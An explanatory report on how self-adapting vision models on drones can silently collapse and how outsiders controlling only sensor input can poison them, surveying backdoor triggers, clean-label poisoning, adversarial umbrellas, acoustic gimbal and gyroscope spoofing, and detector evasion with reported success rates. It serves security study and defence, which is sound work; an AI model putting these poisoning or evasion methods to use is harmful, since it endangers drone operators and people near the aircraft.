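The same method can improve in one long test and collapse in another. EATA's accuracy rose from 31.3% to 36.4% over Lim and colleagues' 20 passes through four kinds of image damage. It fell from 39.6% to 1.0% over Hoang and colleagues' 20 passes through ImageNet-C, while the unadapted model stayed at 18.0%. Hoang and colleagues used a different set of damage types and grouped similar images together. Grouping alone had made little difference in Lim and colleagues' single pass, so the collapse may require both grouping and repetition.

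*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) gives the length of the CCC streams as 7.5 million images. At 30 frames per second, that is about 69 hours of video, or more than 200 flights of 20 minutes. A drone that returns to its original model after every landing would never adapt for that long, but one that keeps its updates could do so within a few months. Its operator might see hundreds of good flights before anything went wrong.

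None of these long tests used a flying drone, and the longest ones used ordinary photographs. CoTTA's results were less worrying in Chen and colleagues' tests on drone images, where it raised the average overlap score by 3.0 points on UAVid and 0.8 on VDD. Those averages do not show how accuracy would change over hundreds of flights.

### Why the drone may not notice

In the lake example, the only warning is a brief drop in confidence at the first roofs. A minute later, the model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) notes that such failures "often occur silently". Tent tends to become less uncertain as it runs, because it trains for low uncertainty.

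The drone could instead check whether its answers have become less varied. In one of Lim and colleagues' tests on the hard level of CCC, the variety of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.88 with its accuracy. But they point out that without true labels, nobody can tell whether a model has collapsed or the scene really is one-sided. A drone that labels every frame "water" could be flying over a lake, or its model could have collapsed and be mislabelling houses.

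Drones don't normally carry a labelled test set, although they could. Schirmer and colleagues gave their monitor 1,000 labelled images from before the domain shift. After each update, the monitor uses these images to recalculate the uncertainty threshold for a likely mistake, then applies it to the new, unlabelled images. The researchers made Tent collapse by setting a very high learning rate, and the monitor raised an alarm soon after the model began giving every image the same label.

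The monitor's guarantee against false alarms depends on an assumption that only labelled images from the new conditions could confirm. For two methods that update only the last layer, the monitor's uncertainty measure failed to trigger an alarm under severe shift, and the researchers had to replace it. Labelled pictures of houses could show that the drone has forgotten how to recognise houses, but not whether its labels for an unfamiliar coastline are right. The smallest drones also have little room to store images, since a thousand would need nearly twice the main memory of Cereda and colleagues' drone.

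Accidental failures are also a security problem because they can be hard to tell from attacks. A model might work for weeks, then gradually start to label roofs as water with high confidence. A long flight over a lake could cause that, and so could someone slowly feeding the drone misleading scenes. Investigators could not tell which had happened from the final parameters. They would need the frames behind the updates, and even those might look innocent, since ordinary, correctly labelled frames of a lake could cause the same failure.

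## How can someone who controls only what a drone senses change what it learns?

If a drone learns from its surroundings, an attacker may be able to change its model by changing those surroundings, without breaking into the drone. Huang and colleagues assume such an attacker in their threat model, which defines what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker manipulates the environment so that the drone's camera, GPS receiver or other sensors collect misleading data, but cannot run code on the drone or tamper with its radio link to the ground station. The attacker therefore cannot interfere with over-the-air updates, for example, but can still place objects in front of a camera or transmit signals towards a sensor.

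Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a grey-box attacker knows part of them, and a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model. Locking the aircraft away does not keep its model secret, because an attacker can buy the same product and reverse-engineer it, as Xie, Fakih and colleagues point out in *FlyTrap*, their 2026 study of attacks on camera drones.

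### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack makes a model misjudge the present input without changing its parameters. A pattern on a coat might stop a drone from detecting the person wearing it, but once the coat is out of view, the model works as it did before. A poisoning attack supplies data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The effect stays in the parameters after the attacker has gone, until later updates overwrite it or someone restores an earlier version. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses both terms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

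If a drone trains on its own predictions, an attacker who controls only its sensor data can poison the model, or corrupt what it learns, because a frame that fools the model can become a training example with the wrong label. If the model is static, the same attacker can only cause wrong predictions, which is called evasion. The lasting damage from poisoning depends on whether the drone trains on the misleading frame, how much that update changes the model, and whether training on later frames reverses the change.

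An attacker may try to make the model worse at everything, though an operator may notice this quickly. Another aim is to cause one chosen error, such as a failure to recognise a particular kind of vehicle, which requires leaving the rest of the model working. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in view. It can be hard to find because the model's clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it judges correctly, may stay high. The attacker has to show the drone the trigger while it learns, and again when the fault should appear. Huang and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which a drone learns to follow tanks with a certain mark and loses them when the enemy removes it.

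### Poisoning without touching a label

In some attacks, the attacker writes the wrong labels directly. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) describes adding mislabelled images to a landing model's training set. Each image contains a trigger, and one might show a safe landing zone labelled as unsafe. This attack requires access to the training set, which the attacker in Huang and colleagues' threat model does not have.

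An attacker who controls only what a drone senses may still be able to influence its training labels if the drone labels its own data. A pseudo-label depends on the image, so changing the image may also change the label. If the label comes from a distance sensor instead, the attacker can try to mislead that sensor, or find a situation in which its reading is correct but the model still learns something wrong from the training example.

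*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) shows how an attacker can plant a backdoor while leaving the training labels correct, a method called clean-label poisoning. The models in this study learn to control a system by imitating recorded actions. The attacker selects recordings in which the demonstrator already took the action the attacker wants, then adds a small patch of pixels to the images without changing the actions. Because the patch keeps appearing with the same action, the model can learn to take that action whenever the patch appears.

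The attacker in that study still edits stored images, but a physical object can replace the patch. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated attacks, the triggers were on obstacles below the drone's flight path. The distance sensor detected a clear path while the camera recorded the trigger. The drone used the sensor's reading to label the camera image, so it learned to associate the trigger with a clear path.

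Poisoning can also affect the software that steers a vehicle. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues altered operational data to plant a backdoor in a low-level controller, choosing changes to make the controlled system respond as strongly as possible at one frequency. In their driving examples, a particular manoeuvre or a patch on the road could trigger the backdoor. They modified the data directly, so their work doesn't show that someone outside the vehicle could produce the same data through its sensors.

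### A running mean under attack

A constructed example with a single adjustable number shows how lasting damage can happen. Suppose a drone follows a vehicle and reduces each view of it to one number, *x*, which is 0 for ordinary views. The drone keeps a running mean, *m*, that starts at 0 and adapts to slow changes such as fading light:

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*x*

It recognises the vehicle as long as *x* is no more than 0.8 below *m*. An attacker now adds something to the vehicle that makes one frame in five give a value of 5. The average input rises to 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and after *t* frames the mean is

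*m* = 1 − 0.99ᵗ

The mean passes 0.8 after 161 frames, or about 5.4 seconds at 30 frames per second. From then on, the drone fails to recognise ordinary views of the vehicle, which still make up four frames in five. The formula treats the input as a steady average, but if exactly every fifth frame is hostile, the mean rises in small jumps and first crosses 0.8 up to ten frames earlier. A static model would keep its mean at 0 and recognise the vehicle throughout.

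The attack works only if the hostile frames are common and extreme enough. At a value of 5, they have to make up more than 16% of the stream. If only one frame in ten is hostile, the mean levels off around 0.5, however long the attack lasts. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a similar model, which keeps a moving centre of normal data and raises an alarm when something falls too far from it. They showed that poisoning can work well when nothing restricts the attacker, but that suitable restrictions put a strict upper limit on what the attacker can gain. One condition they analysed was a cap on the attacker's share of the data.

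The share of a drone's training data that an attacker can influence depends on how long the attacker's object stays in view. A mapping drone may pass the object in a few seconds, whereas a drone following a vehicle sees whatever is on that vehicle for the whole flight.

The order of the frames also affects how many hostile ones are needed. In the mixed stream, the mean passes 0.8 after about 32 hostile frames. If the hostile frames come one after another, it passes 0.8 after 18 frames, or 0.6 seconds, because no ordinary frames pull it back in between.

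If every frame updates the mean, the drone recovers quickly once the attacker leaves. When the mean has only just passed 0.8, one ordinary frame brings it back below that threshold. Falling from 1.0 to below 0.8 takes 23 frames, or less than a second. The mean takes about eight seconds to fall to 0.1, but the drone starts recognising the vehicle again well before then.

Self-labelling can prevent this recovery. Suppose the drone updates the mean only with frames in which it recognises the vehicle, so as not to learn from the background. Until the mean passes 0.8, this makes no difference, because the drone recognises the vehicle in every frame. After that, it rejects the ordinary frames and learns only from the hostile ones. The mean then moves towards 5 instead of 1, and after another 161 frames it is at about 1.95. When the attacker removes the object, the drone rejects every frame, including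 the ordinary ones that could correct the error, so the mean stops changing. Correcting it would require something outside the loop, such as a second sensor, a person, or a stored copy of the original model.

Real vision models have thousands or millions of parameters, so these times don't predict how quickly an attack on a drone would work. But some adaptive vision systems do rely on running averages. AdaptFly, for example, uses one to decide whether a drone's surroundings have changed.

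### The general problem

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, describe the problem more generally. Their learner sorts examples into two classes. Each example is a list of numbers, *x*, with a label *y* of −1 or +1, and the model predicts the sign of *w*ᵀ*x*, where *w* is its list of weights. The examples arrive one at a time, and each one changes the weights:

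*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − ηₜ(∇ℓ + ∇Ω)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step *t*, ℓ is the loss on the current example, Ω is a penalty that discourages large weights, and ∇ denotes the gradient. The running mean follows the same kind of rule, with a loss of ½(*x* − *m*)², a constant learning rate of 0.01 and no penalty.

Wang and Chaudhuri assume a white-box attacker who knows the learning algorithm, any defences, and the whole stream in order, including examples that have not arrived yet. The attacker can change up to *K* examples, but each changed example must stay inside a feasible set. In their experiments, this means that every number in *x* must lie between −1 and 1. Without such a limit, one enormous value could drastically change the model. Physics sets a similar limit for an attacker outside a drone, because a camera can record only a certain range of brightness and there are limits to how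 strange an object can look.

The attacker's goal depends on when people use the model. In the semi-online setting, only the final weights matter, so the attacker maximises *f*(*w*_T), where *T* is the length of the stream and *f* measures the harm, such as the error rate. In the fully online setting, the model is in use throughout, and the attacker maximises the sum

*f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*_T)

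Cereda and colleagues' person-following drone trains on site and then freezes its model, so it resembles the semi-online case. A drone that keeps updating its model during its mission is closer to the fully online case.

Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a changed example affects every later version of the model. Wang and Chaudhuri trace this influence through all the updates to find the most harmful changes. Their attacks change the input *x* but not the label *y*. In their learner, replacing (*x*, *y*) with (−*x*, −*y*) produces the same update, so an attacker who can choose *x* freely gains nothing by also changing *y*.

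The experiments used streams of 400 examples, drawn from handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, emails and artificial data. Attacks that accounted for the order of the stream did more damage than attacks that ignored it or simply flipped labels. When only the final model mattered, the most useful examples to change were near the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and near the beginning if it fell quickly. A drone whose learning rate falls quickly might therefore be most vulnerable just after it starts to learn.

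The semi-online setting was also easier to attack. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest this is because the final model depends heavily on relatively few examples. Freezing a drone's model before the mission may therefore give little protection if the attacker was present during training. This setting is only loosely comparable to Cereda and colleagues' drone, though, because that drone goes through its images five times, so their order matters less.

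*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) gives the attacker a more specific goal, which is to move the learner close to a target model. It calls a defence weak if a simple attack can do this with few examples, and strong if no number of examples is enough. In the running-mean example, a rule that kept hostile frames below one in ten would be a strong defence.

These results apply only partly to drones. Wang and Chaudhuri studied linear models that receive labels from outside, and their examples are independent of one another. A drone's successive frames look alike, and it may generate its own labels. A real attacker also doesn't know what the drone will see next. The theory helps explain what gives an attacker power, but it doesn't predict how many seconds in view would be enough to poison a particular drone's model.

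### Can an attacker steer real sensors?

Several teams have tested whether an outsider can control what a drone senses. None tested whether the drone's model learned anything from the attack, so their results are evidence that an outsider can manipulate the drone's input, but not that doing so poisons the model.

Xie and colleagues used an umbrella with a printed pattern to attack drones that follow a person. Such a drone typically estimates distance from the size of the box its tracker draws around the person. The pattern makes the tracker draw a smaller box inside the umbrella, as if the person had moved away, so the drone flies closer.

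They tested it in ten flights on each of three commercial drones, without knowing how the trackers worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. In six flights it came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, and in three it came within 6 metres, but it never came close enough to hit. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 started about 2 metres away and came within half a metre in six and eight flights respectively. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones. Its pattern looked roughly like a standing person, and it also transferred best between trackers in digital tests.

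The study's headline success rate of 100% comes from a different experiment, in which the attackers knew the tracker and a person carried the drone towards the umbrella until the tracker's box returned to its original size. Two patterns designed to keep working at close range brought the drone within half a metre every time, while four others never did. These trials show where the tracker would have led the drone, but not how the drone would have behaved in flight. Some also started within 9 metres, so they passed the test for that distance automatically.

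Xie and colleagues designed the patterns to maximize the tracker's confidence, because drones act only on confident results. A drone that trains itself only on confident predictions would probably train on frames showing these patterns too. In tests on recorded video, a detector that checks whether a tracked object moves plausibly flagged 60.7% of the basic attacks, but only 2.8% of those designed to evade it.

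Sound can alter a drone's camera view even when the scene stays the same. *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, a 2026 conference poster by Li, Brewington and colleagues, presents an attack called Banshee. It targets the gimbal, a motorised mount that uses motion sensors to keep the camera steady. Certain sounds disturb those sensors, so the camera swings and the tracker may jump from one person to another.

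In simulation, the tracker switched to the attacker's chosen target in 80.6% of trials and lost its target in another 15.5%. These add up to 96.1%, although the poster's abstract gives 98.3%. On a real commercial drone, the attack succeeded in 95.5% of trials, but this figure combines bench tests with flights. The attacker needs a similar gimbal to study beforehand. Some tests used a speaker, while others used a device attached to the gimbal. Attaching the device requires physical access to the drone.

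*Hijacking Attacks on UAV Follow-Me Systems in Realistic Scenarios* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2025) describes how exploiting inaccurate sensors and an unsteady camera raised a hijacking attack's success rate from 47% to 95%. Many trackers update their template from their own predictions. If a hijacked tracker did this, it could gradually replace its picture of the original target with one of the decoy, and the drone might then keep following the decoy after the sound stopped.

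The evidence is weaker for satellite navigation. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) simulated an attacker who sends false signals that gradually pull a drone's estimated position away from the true one. They assumed the attacker could match the timing, strength and direction of genuine signals. The drone steered with a policy that had finished training, and the false position lowered the policy's own estimates of how well the flight would go. An attacker who wanted to teach a controller such as Neural-Fly a false wind would have to keep accelerating the drift, which may make the drift easier to notice.

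An attacker can also add a small false rotation to the readings of the drone's gyroscope, which measures how fast it is turning. Han and Kim studied this attack in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*. PX4 and ArduPilot use gyroscope readings almost immediately to control the motors. They also estimate the gyroscope's error in flight, but this takes longer because they have to infer the error from its effects on the drone's position. In a simulated hover, PX4 needed about 2.5 seconds to begin correcting a constant false rotation, and the drone drifted about 400 metres before returning. A false acceleration with the same initial effect moved it only 2.2 metres.

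Han and Kim then trained an attack policy that varies the false rotation once per second according to how the drone moves. In 85.1% of 1,200 simulated flights, it steered the drone to within 10 metres of a target point that was 220 metres away at the start. In real flights, it succeeded in all seven attempts from about 52 metres. The researchers added the false readings by sending software messages over the drone's radio link, which an attacker who controls only what the drone senses could not do. They cite earlier work in which another team physically produced a controllable gyroscope error on a flying PX4 drone, but they did not combine that method with their policy. In the real flights, the policy also used the drone's own sensor data instead of observations of the drone from outside.

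The autopilot's error estimate is the closest thing in these experiments to online learning, and it made the attack harder. Given time, the autopilot learns a constant false rotation and subtracts it, so the attacker has to keep changing the signal. But if the attacker stopped after the autopilot had learned the false rotation, the autopilot would keep subtracting it, and the drone would turn wrongly until the estimate adjusted, even though the gyroscope readings were now genuine. Han and Kim did not test this. The autopilot would probably recover, because GPS gives it an independent check on where the drone is going.

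## How well do poisoning attacks on self-updating models work?

Attacks on self-updating vision models can work almost every time or hardly at all, depending on the adaptation method, the share of hostile images and what the attacker can see. In one experiment, 5% of the input images were hostile, and a model adapting with Tent mislabeled a target image as the attacker intended in nearly every trial. In another, half of the input images were hostile, spread evenly over time, and the error rate of a model adapting with CoTTA rose by less than two percentage points. All the experiments below tested image classifiers on benchmark photographs, and none used drones or video.

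### Hostile images in a shared batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gave the first demonstration of such an attack. In the system it studied, a model adapts to a batch of images from several users and then returns predictions for all of them. An attacker who submits some of the images can change the predictions for other users' images without altering those images. A static model doesn't have this weakness because it classifies each image separately.

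The attack works by shifting the normalisation statistics. In the earlier lake example, a signal inside the network averaged 2 for water and 8 for roofs, with an overall mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose an attacker replaces one image in ten with one that gives a value of 35. The mean of the batch rises to 8 and the standard deviation to about 9.4. A roof is then normalised to 0 instead of +1, and 0 used to be the midpoint between water and roofs. A real network has many such signals, and Wu and colleagues calculated the pixels of the hostile images so that the combined shift would produce the error they wanted.

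The white-box attacker knew the model's current parameters and could see all the other images in the batch of 200, but did not need to know the adaptation method. In each trial it tried to make the model give one randomly chosen image a randomly chosen wrong label. The table shows how often this worked against Tent, by the share of hostile images in the batch. CIFAR-100-C is a version of CIFAR-10-C with 100 categories.

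| Benchmark | 2.5% hostile | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | – | 23.2% | 45.7% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 26.4% | 72.8% | 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 75.7% | 98.7% | 100% | – |

The attacker could also try to make the model less accurate overall. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error rate on the ordinary images rose from 45% to 75% when 10% of the batch was malicious.

These tests put no limit on how strange the hostile images could look. Wu and colleagues then allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is almost invisible. On ImageNet-C, the attack still succeeded nearly every time against a model that only recalculated its statistics, but the attacker had to control 16% of the batch. They also made hostile images that looked like photographs taken in snow or fog. With 10% of the batch hostile, the snow images fooled Tent in 68% of trials and the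 fog images in 76%.

These results don't show that the model learned anything false. The attack targeted statistics that Tent discards after each batch, and the researchers measured success within the same batch. The attack also worked slightly better on the model that took no training steps. In that respect it resembles evasion more than poisoning, except that it causes errors in images the attacker never altered.

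### Damage that outlasts the hostile images

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) examines lasting damage. The researchers fed hostile images to a model and then measured its accuracy on 1,000 separate images. Their attacker knew which adaptation method the model used and had photographs similar to its training data, but could not see its parameters, design or answers. For most of the attacks, the attacker trained a stand-in model and made images that confused it, hoping they would also confuse the real one.

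The attacks targeted four methods: Tent, RPL, DUA and TTT. RPL resembles Tent but uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. DUA takes no training steps and blends each new image's statistics into a running average. TTT rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the model to recognise the rotation.

DUA was the easiest to attack because random noise was enough and the attacker didn't need a stand-in model. Ten noisy images cut one model's accuracy on undamaged photographs from 76.2% to 41.8%. (The paper's introduction attributes this result to TTT, but the detailed results show a DUA model.) DUA gives the earliest images the most weight, and with this test's settings, the first ten supply more than half of the running average.

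The TTT result is more surprising because the training labels were always correct, since the system rotates the images itself. But the hostile images made the rotation hard to recognise, which led to large corrections in layers that the model also uses to recognise objects. After 50 hostile images, accuracy on blurred photographs had fallen from about 64% to 31%. Training on a task with a known answer, such as the shift test in the tracker TSAT, therefore doesn't rule out poisoning.

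Tent was harder to poison than TTT. Forty batches of 200 hostile images, or 8,000 in all, lowered its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on foggy photographs and 15.2 points on low-contrast ones. RPL lost 7.7 and 10.1 points. Tent calculates fresh statistics for the test images, so its losses must come from the parameters it had learned. Cong and colleagues suggest that TTT is easier to poison because it updates many more parameters than the other methods, which change only the normalisation layers.

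The order of the images mattered a great deal. Adapting to 5,000 ordinary images first raised TTT's accuracy by 8.5 points, but 100 hostile images then lowered it by 22.6 points. Ordinary images helped much more when they came after the hostile ones. When DUA received 500 hostile images followed by 500 ordinary ones, its accuracy on blurred photographs ended at 66%, about the same as after only 50 hostile images. In the opposite order, it ended at 44%.

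Cong and colleagues saw similar recoveries with all four methods and left irreversible damage for future work. All four methods learn from every image they receive, and the study did not test one that selects which images to learn from. Such a model might start rejecting ordinary images, as in the running-mean example, and then it would not recover in the same way.

### How realistic were these attackers?

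*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that both papers may have exaggerated the danger. An adapting model's parameters change after every batch, and an attacker could rarely read them. Users of a shared system also normally can't see each other's images. Su and colleagues further object that Cong's team delivered all the hostile images before ordinary adaptation began. That is true of the main tests, but Cong's team also mixed hostile images into the stream. When each input had a 20% chance of being hostile, Tent lost 2.9 points on undamaged photographs and 11.6 on low-contrast ones.

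Under the stricter rules, the attacker is grey-box: it knows the model's starting parameters, for instance because the model is public, but not how they have changed since. It sees the model's outputs only for its own images. Hostile batches arrive between ordinary ones, so the attack has to work through what the model retains from one batch to the next.

The attack by Wu and colleagues was much weaker under these rules. The adapted version used some of the attacker's own images in place of other users' images. On ImageNet-C, it raised Tent's error rate from 63.5% to 67.2%, even though half of all inputs were hostile. In the original test, 10% hostile inputs raised the error rate by about 30 points. The later test also used more heavily damaged photographs and let the attacker change each pixel by no more than 30% of the brightness range, whereas the original attack had no limit.

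Access to the current parameters explains little of this drop. When Su and colleagues tested their own new attack, Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C was 73.6% with access and 73.9% without. Without access, the attacker got almost the same information by training a copy of the model on the model's answers to the attacker's own images. It probably mattered more that the attacker was assumed to see the other images and share a batch with them. The original attack tailored its pixels to mislead the model about those particular images, through statistics shared across the batch. But no experiment tested these two assumptions separately.

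The new attack keeps the signals that hostile images produce inside the network close to those of ordinary images, so that whatever the model learns from them carries over. One variant makes the model uncertain, with its probability spread over the wrong answers. The other makes it confident in a wrong answer and spreads the mistakes across categories. The table gives error rates on ordinary CIFAR-10-C images, in percent, with half of the input hostile. (The paper calls these figures "attack success rates", so even an unattacked model has one.)

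| Method | No attack | Shared-batch attack, adapted | New attack, uncertain | New attack, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

A static model misclassified 43.8% of the same images. Of the methods in the table, only Tent and EATA ever did worse than that, and EATA only slightly. CoTTA and ROID did much better under attack than the static model. On ImageNet-C, even Tent did better, with an error rate of 78.0% under the strongest attack, compared with 82.1% for the static model. However, these tests used severely damaged photographs, on which adaptation can help a lot. In clear conditions, a static model makes fewer mistakes, and there are more correct predictions for poisoning to spoil.

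Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. Their results support this for CoTTA and ROID, but much less for Tent. Half of the input in their tests was hostile, compared with 2.5% to 20% in the main tests by Wu and colleagues. The figures from Su and colleagues therefore show what an attacker with less knowledge but far more images could do.

CoTTA's resistance has limits too. The researchers also tried images designed simply to fool a static model, concentrated in a short period instead of spread out. These raised CoTTA's error rate on ImageNet-C from 62.5% to 72.4%. CoTTA also lost much of its accuracy in the long tests by Lim and colleagues, which involved no attacker.

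Tent's results on CIFAR-100-C show that the effect of an attack can be hard to separate from the model's own failures. Without any attack, Tent misclassified 60.3% of the images, more than the static model's 46.2%. The uncertain variant of the new attack raised Tent's error rate to 92.1%, but an older poisoning method lowered it to 33.9%. The older method's hostile images seem to have interrupted a failure that was already under way.

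### Errors that appear only with a trigger

In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tried to hide their attack from the operator by causing the model to make errors only on images that carry a trigger. One trigger was a set of patches in the corners of the image, and another was a faint wave pattern across the whole image.

Their grey-box attacker knows the starting model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images. The attacker practises on simulated batches made from its own images, some with the trigger and some without, and tries to find hostile images that shift the batch statistics so that triggered images get the chosen label while the others keep their usual ones. These two goals conflicted at 99.9% of the steps in the calculation, and the researchers prioritised the attack's success over its stealth.

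Half of each 200-image batch was hostile. When the attack targeted Tent, the model gave the attacker's label to 89.6% of CIFAR-10-C images with the wave pattern, compared with 2.9% without an attack. With the attack, the figure was 66.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 96.8% on ImageNet-C. The mix of labels on CIFAR-10-C stayed close to normal, so an operator who watched only how often each label appeared would probably have missed the attack.

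Success depended heavily on the attacker's share of the batch. When the share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, the average success rate fell to about 60%. When the share was usually close to 10%, the average success rate fell to about 38%.

The attack also succeeded more often when image conditions were worse. On CIFAR-100-C, its success rate against Tent with the wave pattern rose from 55% on the most lightly damaged images to 77% on the most heavily damaged. On CIFAR-10-C, it was 95% in simulated fog and 76% when only the brightness had changed. A drone might therefore be most vulnerable in conditions such as fog, where adapting would help it most.

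EATA and SAR skip images that the model is uncertain about, but this gave no protection. The attack succeeded in 90.2% of cases against EATA and 95.9% against SAR, because the model was more confident about the hostile images than about ordinary ones. CoTTA reduced the success rate to 13.6%, but a modified attack raised it to 41.4%.

This looks like a backdoor, but it may not last. The hostile images were in the same batch as the triggered ones, and Nguyen and Nguyen did not test whether the trigger still worked once the hostile images were gone. A lasting backdoor would be much more useful to an attacker, who could plant it one day and use it on another.

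### Poison that spreads through shared updates

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) simulated federated learning with ten devices that each adapt to their own images. Five of the devices were hostile, and half of the images on each of those five were poisoned, or a quarter of all images. The attacker could see the combined model that the server sends out, but not the honest devices' images or updates.

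The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-100-C images that the models classified correctly. The last column covers the unpoisoned images on the hostile devices. The rows with sharing use the weighted average described earlier.

| Method | No attack | Honest devices under attack | Hostile devices, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 54.3 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| Tent, no sharing | 68.6 | 67.2 | 52.9 |
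| Tent, with sharing | 68.1 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| CoTTA, no sharing | 66.2 | 61.7 | 48.2 |
| CoTTA, with sharing | 65.9 | 50.7 | 51.2 |

The honest devices running Tent lost 13 points of accuracy with sharing, compared with about one point without it. Sharing left them only slightly better than a static model. The hostile devices did a little better on their ordinary images when they shared, because averaging diluted their poison. But the honest devices lost far more than the hostile ones gained, and average accuracy across all ten devices was 55.6% with sharing and 60.1% without.

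Honest devices with CoTTA lost even more and became less accurate than the static model. Iftee and colleagues don't explain part of that loss. Honest CoTTA devices lost 4.5 points even when they shared nothing, so the hostile devices should not have been able to affect them. The damage was smaller on CIFAR-10-C, where honest devices with Tent lost about 3 points from sharing and remained far more accurate than the static model. Three other ways of combining the models gave almost the same results on both benchmarks.

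Iftee and colleagues also report that more frequent sharing makes the attack more damaging. As the number of sharing rounds rose from 75 to 1,500, average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell from 63.5% to 47.0%. But they increased the number of rounds by cutting the batch size from 200 images to 10. A batch of ten gives each hostile image more weight, and its statistics are less reliable even without an attack. More frequent sharing may well be harmful, but this test does not separate its effect from that of smaller batches.

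When drones in a fleet share model updates, a drone can have a poisoned model without ever having been near the attacker. Restoring that drone's original model would not help for long, because the next round of sharing could poison it again. The operator would have to clean the combined model and find the drones that are still learning from hostile scenes.

An attacker might be able to affect half the fleet without breaking into any of the drones. If several drones patrol the same road, one object beside it could appear in all of their training data. In the simulation, accuracy fell further as more devices became hostile.

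The test also gives operators little reason to accept this risk, because sharing changed accuracy by less than half a point when there was no attack. A real fleet might benefit more, for example if one drone met fog before the others, but its operator would need to measure that benefit before relying on it.

### From benchmark images to a drone's camera

A single drone has no other users, so its batch consists of its own recent frames. At 30 frames per second, a 200-frame batch covers 6.7 seconds, and the 5% of hostile images that were enough on ImageNet-C would fill a third of a second. But the attacker in that experiment knew the other 190 images exactly, which an attacker beside a road would not. A ground server that adapts one model to images from a whole fleet would be the closest match to these shared-batch experiments.

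If a drone updates its model one frame at a time, no other image shares the batch statistics, so the attacks by Wu and colleagues and by Nguyen and Nguyen would lose their main mechanism. Lasting poisoning would still be possible. DUA and TTT, which learned from one image at a time in the tests by Cong and colleagues, were the easiest to poison. Each hostile frame also determines a whole update.

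Consecutive video frames look alike, which probably helps the attacker. An attacker's object that enters the drone's view produces a run of hostile frames, much like the concentrated attacks that Su and colleagues tested. With the confident variant of their attack, concentrating the hostile batches raised EATA's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 45.2% to 51.0%.

Similar frames could also slow recovery. The ordinary images that repaired the poisoned models had the same kind of damage as the test images. When Cong and colleagues adapted models to one kind of damage and tested them on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A drone that left a hostile scene and then flew over a lake for ten minutes might regain little of its ability to recognise houses.

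The largest gap between these experiments and a physical attack is that most of the attacks calculated a separate pattern for each hostile image and could change every pixel in it. A printed pattern is the same in every frame, fills only part of the view, and looks different as the distance, angle and light change. Even the printed umbrellas of Xie and colleagues, which did not have to change a model's parameters, mostly failed on commercial drones. The attack on DUA may be easier to reproduce physically because it used random noise, which needs much less precision. Smoke or a bright light might disturb a running average in a similar way, but these experiments did not test that.

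An outsider also gets less feedback than the attacker in the strictest benchmark tests. Su and colleagues let the attacker see the model's answers to its hostile images, including the probabilities, whereas someone watching a drone sees only how it moves. When the attacker had only the starting model to work from, the confident variant raised EATA's error rate on CIFAR-10-C to only 23.3%, compared with 45.2% with feedback. A simpler version of the uncertain attack still raised Tent's error rate to 63.0% without any feedback.

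How long the attacker's object must stay in view depends on how the drone updates its model. If a drone trained on every frame at 30 frames per second, the ten images that damaged DUA would take a third of a second, and the 50 that damaged TTT would take less than two seconds. The 8,000 images used against Tent would take almost four and a half minutes, which is plausible only if the drone is following the object. If the drone trained on only one frame in ten, as TSAT does, each attack would take ten times as long.

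A drone that keeps learning might also recover quickly once it leaves the attacker behind, since the 500 ordinary images that repaired DUA amount to about 17 seconds of video. A drone that freezes its model before the mission, like the one built by Cereda and colleagues, could not recover this way.

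## What happened when learning drones were poisoned in simulation?

Huang and colleagues poisoned the vision models of simulated drones while the drones were learning in flight. In all four missions, the model learned to make the attacker's chosen mistake when a trigger was in view. The attack success rate, measured on images that contained the trigger, rose from 0% before the flights to between 56% and 96%. The attacker placed the triggers in the scene that the drone flew through, whereas most benchmark attacks alter stored photographs. The researchers staged the attacks mainly to test FIRA, their crash-investigation system.

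### The missions and the triggers

The drone was a standard simulated quadrotor called Iris. Its PX4 or ArduPilot firmware ran on a workstation, and the Gazebo simulator supplied the physics, sensor readings and scenery. Depending on the mission, the drone had to land on a pad, avoid obstacles, follow a target, or work out its location by recognising a road, a gas station and a house.

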